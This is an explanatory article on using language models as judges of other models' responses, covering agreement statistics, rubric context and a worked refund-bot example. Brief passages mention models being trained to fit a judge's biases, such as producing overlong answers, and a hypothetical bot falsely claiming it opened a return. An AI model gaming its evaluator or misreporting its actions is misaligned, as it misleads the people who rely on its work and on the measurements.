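# Using a language model to rate responses as a human rater would: context, rubrics, cost and agreement

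## What is a judge model, and why use one?

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that rates another model's responses in place of a human rater. Companies and researchers who build chatbots, summarizers or support assistants need to know how good the responses are, and most open-ended requests have no answer key. They can pay people to rate the responses, but since 2023 they have increasingly used a judge instead, with written instructions on what to rate and how. Research papers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model), and some call the judge an autorater or a grader.

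Formally, a judge is a function. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the response, $C$ is the evaluation context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The evaluation context is everything the judge receives besides the response itself: the question that prompted it, the instruction to the judge, and sometimes a rubric (written criteria and score descriptions), a reference answer known to be good, or a few examples of earlier ratings. The verdict may be a number, a label, a choice between responses or a written critique. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give nearly the same formula but put the model's probability distribution where $J$ stands. A language model generates its verdict piece by piece from such a distribution, so the same input can yield a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

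Changing $C$ changes the judge, even when the underlying model stays the same, so "GPT-4 rated the answers" is an incomplete description of a judge. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right. Checking that requires comparing the verdict with human labels, the ratings that people gave to the same responses.

### Three forms of judging

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response at a time. Scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 are common, and some designers use a continuous scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same question. The designer decides whether to allow ties, and some setups separate "both good" from "both bad". In a third form, the judge answers yes or no on a single criterion, such as whether a source article supports a given sentence. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation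 to Judgment*, also describe listwise judging, which extends the pairwise form to three or more responses.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between comparing responses and scoring each one separately, which is called pointwise judging. Comparing every pair among $n$ systems takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons per question, which is 15 for six systems and 1,225 for fifty, while pointwise judging takes only $n$ scores. But a pointwise judge may give the same score to two responses that differ slightly in quality, and its absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Scores can be converted into comparisons (the higher score wins, equal scores tie), whereas a single comparison doesn't show whether both responses were poor.

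Yes-or-no checks make each step easier for the judge, and a developer can see exactly which requirement a response failed. But a response can pass every check and still be bad for a reason that none of them covers.

### A bare call

Suppose an online shop runs a support bot. A customer asks how long they have to return a product, and the bot answers "60 days". The shop's developers want to rate this answer, and they write about the shortest prompt that could do it:

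> Rate the support bot's answer from 1 to 5. The customer asked how long they have to return a product. The bot answered "60 days".

In the notation above, $x$ is "60 days" and $C$ is the rest of the prompt. The developers send the prompt to a language model, which returns text. The text might be just "4", or it might be a short paragraph with praise for the answer's directness, criticism of its brevity, and a 4 at the end.

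The call returns a number, but the number is hard to interpret because the prompt does not define a 4 or include the shop's returns policy. Even early research prompts contained more. The default pointwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues used in 2023 named six qualities to consider (including accuracy and depth), asked for a short explanation before the rating, and specified the rating's format.

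### From the judge's text to a score

That fixed format helps a program find the verdict in the judge's text, a step called parsing. Zheng and colleagues told the judge to put its rating inside double square brackets so that a simple rule could extract it. Without such an instruction, the wording varies. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1", which express the same choice but may need different extraction rules.

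They also warn that these rules can fail without producing an error message. If the refund judge replied "On a scale of 1 to 5, this deserves a 4", a rule that takes the first number it finds would record a 1. One remedy is constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only tokens (words or pieces of words) that fit a required structure. A program can then always read the output, though Gu and colleagues note that the restriction can distort the model's probabilities and lower the quality of what it writes.

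The developer also needs a rule for any replies that still don't parse. The program can ask again, drop the item or fill in a default score. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses average 4.2 and the program records a 1 for each of the 50 whose ratings it could not parse. The overall average falls to 4.04, although no response got worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax model families, treats parsing failures and fallback rules as part of a judge's reliability, along with its accuracy and biases.

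A developer can also get more out of a pointwise judge than the single digit it prints. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, noticed that judges tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, and that on some tasks one digit (often 3 on a 1-to-5 scale) dominates. Many responses then tie. Their solution was to weight each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model assigns to it:

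$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

If the refund judge put a probability of 0.1 on a 3, 0.6 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 5, the score would be 4.2. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each item and estimated each score's probability from how often it appeared.

People seldom need a score for just one response. The shop would run its bot on several hundred customer questions, have the judge rate every answer, and compare the average with that of the previous version of the bot. Pairwise verdicts give a win rate in the same way, and yes-or-no checks give a pass rate. Averaging reduces only random errors. If the judge is too harsh on some answers and too generous on others, more or less at random, the errors mostly cancel over a few hundred items. But if it is generous to every confident-sounding answer, the errors don't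 cancel, and a larger test set gives a more precise average that is still too high.

### Where the method came from

Before judge models, automatic evaluation of text mostly meant counting shared words. BLEU, published in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes very short outputs. ROUGE (2004) counts the word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries that people wrote. These metrics cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same text.

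Metrics such as BLEU measure wording rather than meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because it repeats the words "people like", even though only the sentence about imported cars has the same meaning as the reference. BLEU also barely penalizes a sentence that swaps cause and effect, since nearly all the short word sequences stay the same. The paper's proposed metric, also called BERTScore, compares numerical representations of words in their context, so "foreign" and "imported" can count as a near match. It still requires a reference text for each item, which is awkward for a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", where two excellent responses may have very little in common.

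Human raters can judge paraphrases and travel blogs, but they are slow and expensive. For their 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on answers to only 80 questions. A team that changes its model every week cannot run a study like that for each new version. Raters also disagree with one another, so a single rater's label is a noisy measurement.

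Two papers from the first half of 2023 argued that a language model could fill the gap. In *G-Eval*, published in March, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence. The model wrote its own list of evaluation steps, then used them to score each text. The researchers compared these scores with existing human ratings by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). On news summaries, GPT-4 averaged 0.514 over four qualities, while three versions of ROUGE scored between 0.165 and 0.205. On dialogue responses, GPT-4 reached 0.588, compared with 0.259 for BLEU.

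This was a large improvement on word counting, but a correlation of 0.514 still leaves a lot of disagreement about individual summaries. The gain over the best earlier metric on the same summaries, a smaller trained model called UniEval, was much slimmer (0.514 against 0.474). Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to summaries by human writers, even when human raters had preferred the human ones.

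The paper by Zheng and colleagues followed in June and did more to popularize the method. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories from writing to math, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered, and both GPT-4 and human raters compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of first answers, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous chatbots.

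These figures are the source of the often repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, and they leave out ties. In the first-answer comparison, Zheng and colleagues removed every case in which either GPT-4 or the human called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. That left 859 of 1,343 votes, so the 85% covers only the clearer cases. With the removed cases included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, where random choice would give 33%. By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement without ties has not risen much since. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. The judge with the highest chance-corrected agreement, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice on 84.9% of items without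 ties.

### What people use judges for

Judge models were first used in benchmarks, and this is still their most visible use. A judge can grade open-ended answers, which lets a benchmark's makers add a new model to the ranking within hours. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, uses four judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They ranked the tested models in almost the same order (a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that the ranking depends little on which of them is used, but all four could still differ from a human magistrate.

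Companies use judges to test products. A developer who edits a support bot's instructions can rerun a fixed set of customer questions and see within minutes whether the average score went up or down. Norman and colleagues refer to hundreds of documented deployments in which judges help evaluate a production system.

In safety evaluation, the judge checks whether a response is harmful, biased or in breach of a policy. Li and colleagues divide these judges into general-purpose models that apply a written policy and smaller models trained specifically on safety data. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a bias benchmark covering areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to sort responses into three classes. Its labels matched a human's on 98.8% of 720 responses. The human was one of the benchmark's authors, who did not see the judge's labels but knew the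 study's hypotheses, so the figure needs replication with independent raters.

Training may be the use with the most at stake. A judge can choose which examples go into a model's training data, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A judge's mistakes then affect the model's behavior as well as the measurement of its quality. If the judge overrates long answers, the model learns to write them. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that models could end up fitted to the judge's criteria and drift away from what the task requires.

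### What the judge has to go on

In all of these uses, an ordinary judge decides from $x$, $C$ and general knowledge from its training. You et al. point out that this works well enough when the response contains most of what a rater needs, but fails when the verdict depends on something outside the prompt, such as a file the response refers to or a fact the model never learned. Some newer judges can search for missing evidence or run code before they decide, but even these must first identify what to look for.

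A human rater for the online shop has probably read its returns policy, seen examples of good and bad answers in a briefing, and learned whether the ratings will decide a product launch or just help make small changes to the bot's tone. Little of this appears on the rater's screen, so people who write a judge's prompt from that screen easily forget to include it.

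## How is agreement with human raters measured?

To find out whether a judge rates as people do, a developer runs it on responses people have already rated and compares the verdicts. Suppose the online shop's raters check 100 of the support bot's answers, pass 80 and fail 20. The judge, which is not given their labels, passes 76 of the 80 answers the raters passed and 10 of the 20 they failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
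|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the judge and the human raters gave the same verdict, here (76 + 10)/100 = 86%. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many of the responses were good. A program that passed every response would agree with these raters 80% of the time.

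Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. People pass 80% of the answers and the judge passes 86%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of the time, and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time. Chance agreement $p_e$ is therefore 71.6%. With observed agreement $p_o$ at 86%,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.716}{1 - 0.716} \approx 0.51$$

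The judge's agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect, while the program that passes everything gets a kappa of exactly 0. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) follows a 1977 convention that labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The cut-offs are arbitrary. A kappa of 0.51 may be high enough for comparing two versions of a bot and far too low for blocking dangerous answers.

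The shop can't tell from either number which mistakes the judge makes. Sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, is 76/80 = 95%. Specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails, is only 10/20 = 50%, which is probably the most important fact about this judge. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 72.5%. A judge that guesses, or that always gives the same verdict, scores 50%.

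### When one label dominates

The next example keeps the judge's 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity and changes only the share of good answers in the test set.

| Answers that people pass | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 0.45 | 72.5% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 71.6% | 0.51 | 72.5% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 0.23 | 72.5% |

The last row has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. Nearly every answer in it is good, so the human raters and the judge both pass nearly everything, and chance agreement is already 92.3%. The judge loses most of the remaining 7.7 points by failing 5% of a very large number of good answers. In the extreme case, where the correct label is always the same, kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. Norman and colleagues found that one benchmark's standard setup always put the preferred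 response first, which gives every judge a kappa of 0 until someone shuffles the order.

Real test sets are often this lopsided. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. In safety evaluation, almost all responses may deserve the same label, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentage agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

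Some researchers replace kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for test sets in which most items deliberately share one label, and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) fixes chance agreement between two labels at 50%. AC1 lowers its estimate of chance agreement as the labels become more lopsided. The shop's judge scores 0.72 on PABAK and 0.80 on AC1, well above its kappa of 0.51, but the program that passes everything would still score 0.60 and 0.76. Both measures avoid kappa's penalty for a lopsided test set, but they are much less useful than kappa for detecting a judge that never fails anything.

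In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for using balanced accuracy because it does not change with the proportion of each label in the data. They describe two judges that Meta tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The first judge caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher raw agreement (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

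The argument is convincing if the aim is to estimate how often each system breaks the policy. It is weaker for a team that must read every flagged response, since the first judge produces nearly twice as many false alarms. Balanced accuracy also takes the human label as correct, whereas kappa treats the judge and the person as two fallible raters, which fits better when the label is one person's opinion.

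### Scores and rankings

Many rubrics ask for a score instead of a pass. Here are invented scores for four responses, from people and from two judges:

| Response | People | Generous judge | Muddled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The generous judge gives one point too many every time. The muddled judge gets two scores right and swaps the other two.

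Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{s_x \, s_y}$$

Here $x$ stands for the human's scores and $y$ for the judge's, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations. The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(x, y)$, multiplies each response's distance from the human's average by its distance from the judge's average, then takes the mean of these products. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of responses. It subtracts the number of pairs that the two raters order differently from the number they order the same way, then divides by the total number of pairs. (Variants adjust for ties, which are common on a five-point scale.)

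All three subtract out any constant shift, so they cannot detect a judge that is too generous throughout. The intraclass correlation can. It estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The rater term is the variance that arises because some raters score higher than others. The "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation includes this term. The "consistency" version leaves it out and would give the generous judge a perfect 1, so anyone who reports an intraclass correlation needs to say which version they used.

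Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within each response, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if the same ratings were spread over the responses at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. The user chooses how to measure the distance between ratings, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) fits this choice to each benchmark's scale. For plain labels, any mismatch counts as full disagreement. For scores, squared distance counts 4 versus 5 as a much smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Weighted versions of kappa similarly give partial credit for close scores.

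| Measure | Generous judge | Muddled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute) | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa (unweighted) | −0.23 | 0.33 |

The generous judge's scores correlate perfectly with people's scores but never match them. Which judge is better depends on the use. The generous judge is ideal for picking the best of several responses. But if the shop releases only answers that score 4 or more, the generous judge lets through answers that people would give a 3.

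Real judges usually differ less neatly, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns with Pearson correlation, kappa and alpha. But the choice of measure can still change whether a judge passes. Han and colleagues had 54 models check answers against known correct ones, on 1,994 items that three experts had also scored. The scores from 36 of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 of those models also passed a test based on kappa.

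### Single responses and whole systems

A judge can be unreliable on single responses and still put systems in the right order, because its random errors mostly cancel in an average. Collot and colleagues work out what happens with pass rates. If a system's true pass rate is $x$, the judge will measure

$$y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$$

For the shop's judge, a bot with a true pass rate of 80% measures 86%, and one with 70% measures 81.5%. The order is right, but a gap of 10 points has shrunk to 4.5. The factor is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.45. A low J therefore means that the developer needs more test questions to detect the same improvement. J and balanced accuracy always rank judges identically, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced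 accuracy found the one that ranked systems best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for raw agreement. (The same formula can also be run backwards to correct a measured pass rate, given reliable estimates of the two error rates.)

All of this assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on every system, which may well be false. Suppose its specificity is 50% for a bot that sounds confident and 90% for a bot that hedges. The confident bot's true pass rate is 70%, but the judge passes 81.5% of its responses. The hedging bot's true pass rate is higher, at 80%, but the judge passes only 78% of its responses and so ranks the two bots in the wrong order. A developer who wants to trust a ranking should measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

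Researchers usually compare a judge's ranking of systems with the human ranking using Spearman correlation or Kendall's tau. Five systems form only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems lowers tau from 1 to 0.8. A high correlation across so few systems is weak evidence of agreement, and it gives almost no information about whether the judge can be trusted to filter individual responses.

### People as the yardstick

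Whether a kappa of 0.51 is good depends on how well people agree with one another on the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured Krippendorff's alpha among human raters on 20 datasets. It was 0.28 for choosing between chatbot responses, 0.60 for rating summaries and 0.88 for naming the object in a small photograph. A score of 0.5 would therefore be very good for a judge on the first task and poor on the last. The paper also notes that individual raters often disagree with the majority label, so even a careful person would not score 100% against it.

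The comparison has to be fair to the person. The average of several raters is a steadier target than any one of them, because their individual quirks partly cancel. If a judge correlates $r$ with single raters, and the raters correlate $r_{HH}$ with one another, its correlation with the average of $k$ raters is about

$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured agreement can depend on whether judges are compared with single raters or with the raters' average. Five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, and three people also scored each answer. On task quality, the judges correlated 0.418 with single raters, while the raters correlated 0.474 with one another. The judges' correlation rises to 0.519 against the average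 of all three raters, as the formula predicts. A paper that compared 0.519 with 0.474 would report that the judges agreed with raters better than the raters agreed with one another, even though the judges' scores had not changed.

A fair comparison holds out one rater and compares both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two. The held-out rater correlates more strongly with that average (about 0.55) than the judges do (about 0.49). It is also fair to compare the judge with each rater separately and average the results, as Han and colleagues do for kappa.

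Agreement among model judges is no substitute for either method. When the same five judges scored linguistic acceptability, their correlation with one another was 0.356, nearly the same as the 0.357 between human raters, but their correlation with human raters was only 0.207.

A single overall agreement score can also mix easy items with contested ones. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore groups the items by how uncertain the human labels are, which shows whether a judge fails on items where raters all agree or only on items where they disagree with each other.

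### The alternative annotator test

Even after a fair comparison, the developer must still decide whether 0.49 is close enough to 0.55. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this decision into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

With three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, the test first leaves Ana out and checks whether the judge's rating of each response is closer than hers to Ben's and Carla's. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For scores, the test uses the root mean squared distance from their scores. If Ben gives a response 4, Carla 5, Ana 3 and the judge 4, the judge's distance is 0.71 and Ana's is 1.58, so the judge is closer.

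$\rho^f$ is the share of responses on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and $\rho^h$ is the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. Suppose the judge is closer on 25 of 100 responses, Ana is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.70 and $\rho^h$ is 0.75, so Ana is slightly better.

Since a judge is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues subtract a cost allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the human's side. A paired t-test then checks whether the data support

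$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

They suggest an allowance of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the judge beats Ana with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.02) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.25).

The procedure then leaves out Ben, and then Carla. A correction limits false wins across the three tests. The winning rate is the share of raters the judge beats, and the judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging $\rho^f$ over all the raters, because this average does not depend on the allowance.

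They tried the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, news summaries, emotional support for queer teenagers and photographs of skin lesions. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two were tested on only eight datasets because they cannot read images. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets, but only 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. When four rated examples were added to the prompt, at least one model also passed on a ninth dataset, the news summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench. These models are now old, but judges' results are still typically uneven across models and datasets.

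The outcome depends heavily on the allowance. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A researcher should therefore fix the allowance before seeing the results. Lopsided labels can also make the test misleading. On the summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest average $\rho^f$ of the six models, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. This happened because of one criterion, consistency. People gave a 5 for consistency in 89% of cases, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time.

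The original test needs a set of items that the same people have all rated, which crowdsourced datasets rarely include. Omar and colleagues, including the original test's three inventors, removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the data show that disagreement, $1 - \alpha$, rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human raters' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

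Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed the test with a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. One dataset also had independently known correct labels. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as a person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did. When people barely agree with each other (human alpha below 0.1), a judge that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

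### What a report of agreement should state

The treatment of ties can affect measured agreement more than the choice of judge. On MT-Bench in 2023, GPT-4's agreement with human raters was 85% when ties and order-dependent verdicts were excluded and 66% when they were included. Ties also seem to explain a mismatch in the figures that Norman and colleagues give for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, which are 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. With three equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes items that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

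Measured agreement depends on how the developer treats abstentions. Suppose a model judge returns no usable verdict on 8 of 100 responses and agrees with human raters on 82 of the other 92. Its agreement is 89% if the developer drops the missing verdicts and 82% if the developer counts them as errors. A report should include the number of missing verdicts and how they were treated.

Researchers should also explain how they combined the ratings. The human label may be a majority vote, an average or one person's opinion, and each gives the model a different target to match. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds that forcing raters to choose one option loses information when they find several reasonable, so readers need to know which answers the raters could give. Averages over criteria can hide low agreement on a single criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury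 to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, three judges from the Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families had overall kappas between 0.56 and 0.75, but kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Each figure also needs a confidence interval. With 100 responses, the shop's raw agreement of 86% has a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 92%, and its kappa of 0.51 could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.7. Specificity is calculated from only 20 bad answers, so its interval is about 30% to 70%, and the shop can't yet tell whether its judge catches most bad answers. Labeling another hundred answers at random would add only about 20 bad ones, so the shop would do better to look for likely failures and have people label those. This would change the mix of good and bad answers, and therefore raw agreement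 and kappa, so the report should include the full table of counts.

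## What must the judge be shown besides the response?

A judge may disagree with human raters only because its prompt lacks information they had. A good rule of thumb is to list everything the raters saw or knew when they labeled a response, then check that the judge's prompt includes each item.

Researchers who collect their own human labels can instead show people what the judge receives. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses, the human raters worked from the judge's exact prompt. In *The Culture Within* (2026), which tests whether responses follow a country's documented norms, people and judges saw the same norm, situation, question and response. People agreed with a Gemma judge on 86% of labels (kappa 0.72) and with a Qwen judge on 87% (kappa 0.73). Even with the same information, the judges were stricter, accepting about 49% of the responses while people accepted 59%.

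Giving the judge and the human raters the same information makes the comparison fair, but both can still lack something essential. If neither has the online shop's returns policy, they may agree perfectly that "60 days" is a good answer even if it is wrong.

It also matters which people the judge is supposed to match. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries, each rated by a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The two groups seem to have rated different things, and a prompt that just asks the judge to "rate as a human would" doesn't specify which.

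### The refund example, item by item

The shortest prompt for the shop's judge contained a paraphrase of the customer's question, the answer "60 days" and a request for a score from 1 to 5, but the shop's own raters knew much more than that.

The human raters could read the whole conversation. The customer had said that a pair of headphones arrived on September 10 before asking how long there was to send them back, so the question was about that order, not returns in general. The full request also includes the shop's standing instructions to the bot, such as "always state a deadline as a date". Customers never see these instructions, and developers can easily leave them out of a judge's prompt.

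Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect of one such omission. They showed a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) each user's request without its requirements on format, length and keywords. A model then revised its responses using the judge's feedback, and a program counted how many requirements the responses met. The share of requirements met fell by 8 points. It rose by about 6 points when the researchers told the model to revise without giving it feedback.

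The judge also needs to know the customer's circumstances and purpose. This customer was about to pay for return shipping, so a slightly wrong answer could cost them the postage. The same answer might do little harm to someone who was only browsing.

So far the judge could still reasonably give a 4, because "60 days" is direct and plausible (many shops allow that long). The rating changes only when the judge is given the document the answer depends on, the shop's return policy. The policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, so "60 days" is wrong.

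The judge also needs the dates of the conversation and the policy. The customer's 30 days ran out on October 10 and the conversation took place on October 14, so even "30 days" would have been an incomplete answer. The 30-day policy replaced a 60-day one on September 1, so the bot's answer would have been right in August. A developer who reruns old conversations with today's policy in the prompt will mark some answers wrong that were correct at the time.

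If the bot can take actions, the judge needs a record of them and of their results. Suppose the bot had added, "I've opened a return for you." The judge can't tell from the response whether that is true. It would need the log to see that the bot sent a request to the returns system and got an error back.

Finally, the judge needs the instructions that the raters received. The shop told them to give a 1 to any answer with a wrong deadline, however polite, and not to mark answers down for being short. Without these instructions, the judge has to infer the shop's priorities and may well mark short answers down. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, an expert and the judge (Llama 3.3 70B) used the same codebook. On the hardest label, their kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts, so most of the remaining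 difficulty probably lay in the label itself. The prompt should also include any rated examples from the briefing. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), judges that were shown people's ratings of other responses to the same request matched carefully checked labels more closely.

With all of this added, the prompt might look as follows (a real one would contain the conversation word for word):

Suppose a customer tells a support bot on October 14, 2026 that a pair of headphones arrived on September 10, mentions being about to pay for return shipping, and asks how long there is to send them back. The bot answers "60 days" without looking up the order or the policy. To rate that answer from 1 to 5 as a human rater would, the judge must be shown the dated conversation and the record of the bot's actions. It also needs the returns policy, in force since September 1, 2026, which allows returns within 30 days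 of delivery, and the bot's standing instruction to always state a deadline as a date. Finally, it needs the human raters' instructions, which are to give a 1 to any answer with a wrong deadline, however polite, and not to mark an answer down for being short.

### Does context change the verdicts?

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines requests that don't reveal who is asking or why. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" may need a different answer for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which of 3,580 queries from five existing test sets needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 did. The models also wrote the context as follow-up questions with possible answers, such as whether the coffee drinker has high blood pressure. People who checked a sample of 154 queries rated about 76%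 of the follow-up questions as important.

Three pairs of models then answered the queries, and raters chose the better response in each pair. In the first condition nobody saw any context, in the second only the raters saw it, and in the third the models that wrote the responses saw it too. Five judges rated each pair of responses. People supplied 2,700 ratings, three for each of 100 queries in each condition and for each pair of models.

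Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters who voted with the majority. Context raised agreement by about 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges. Among human raters, most gains were 3 to 5 points, and only one gain, of nearly 9 points, was statistically significant. With context, raters also cited surface qualities such as style, tone and length as their reason less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

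Some rankings flipped. The table gives the percentages of queries that the first and second models in each pair won. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs. Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | Judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs. Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
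| | Judges | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs. Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

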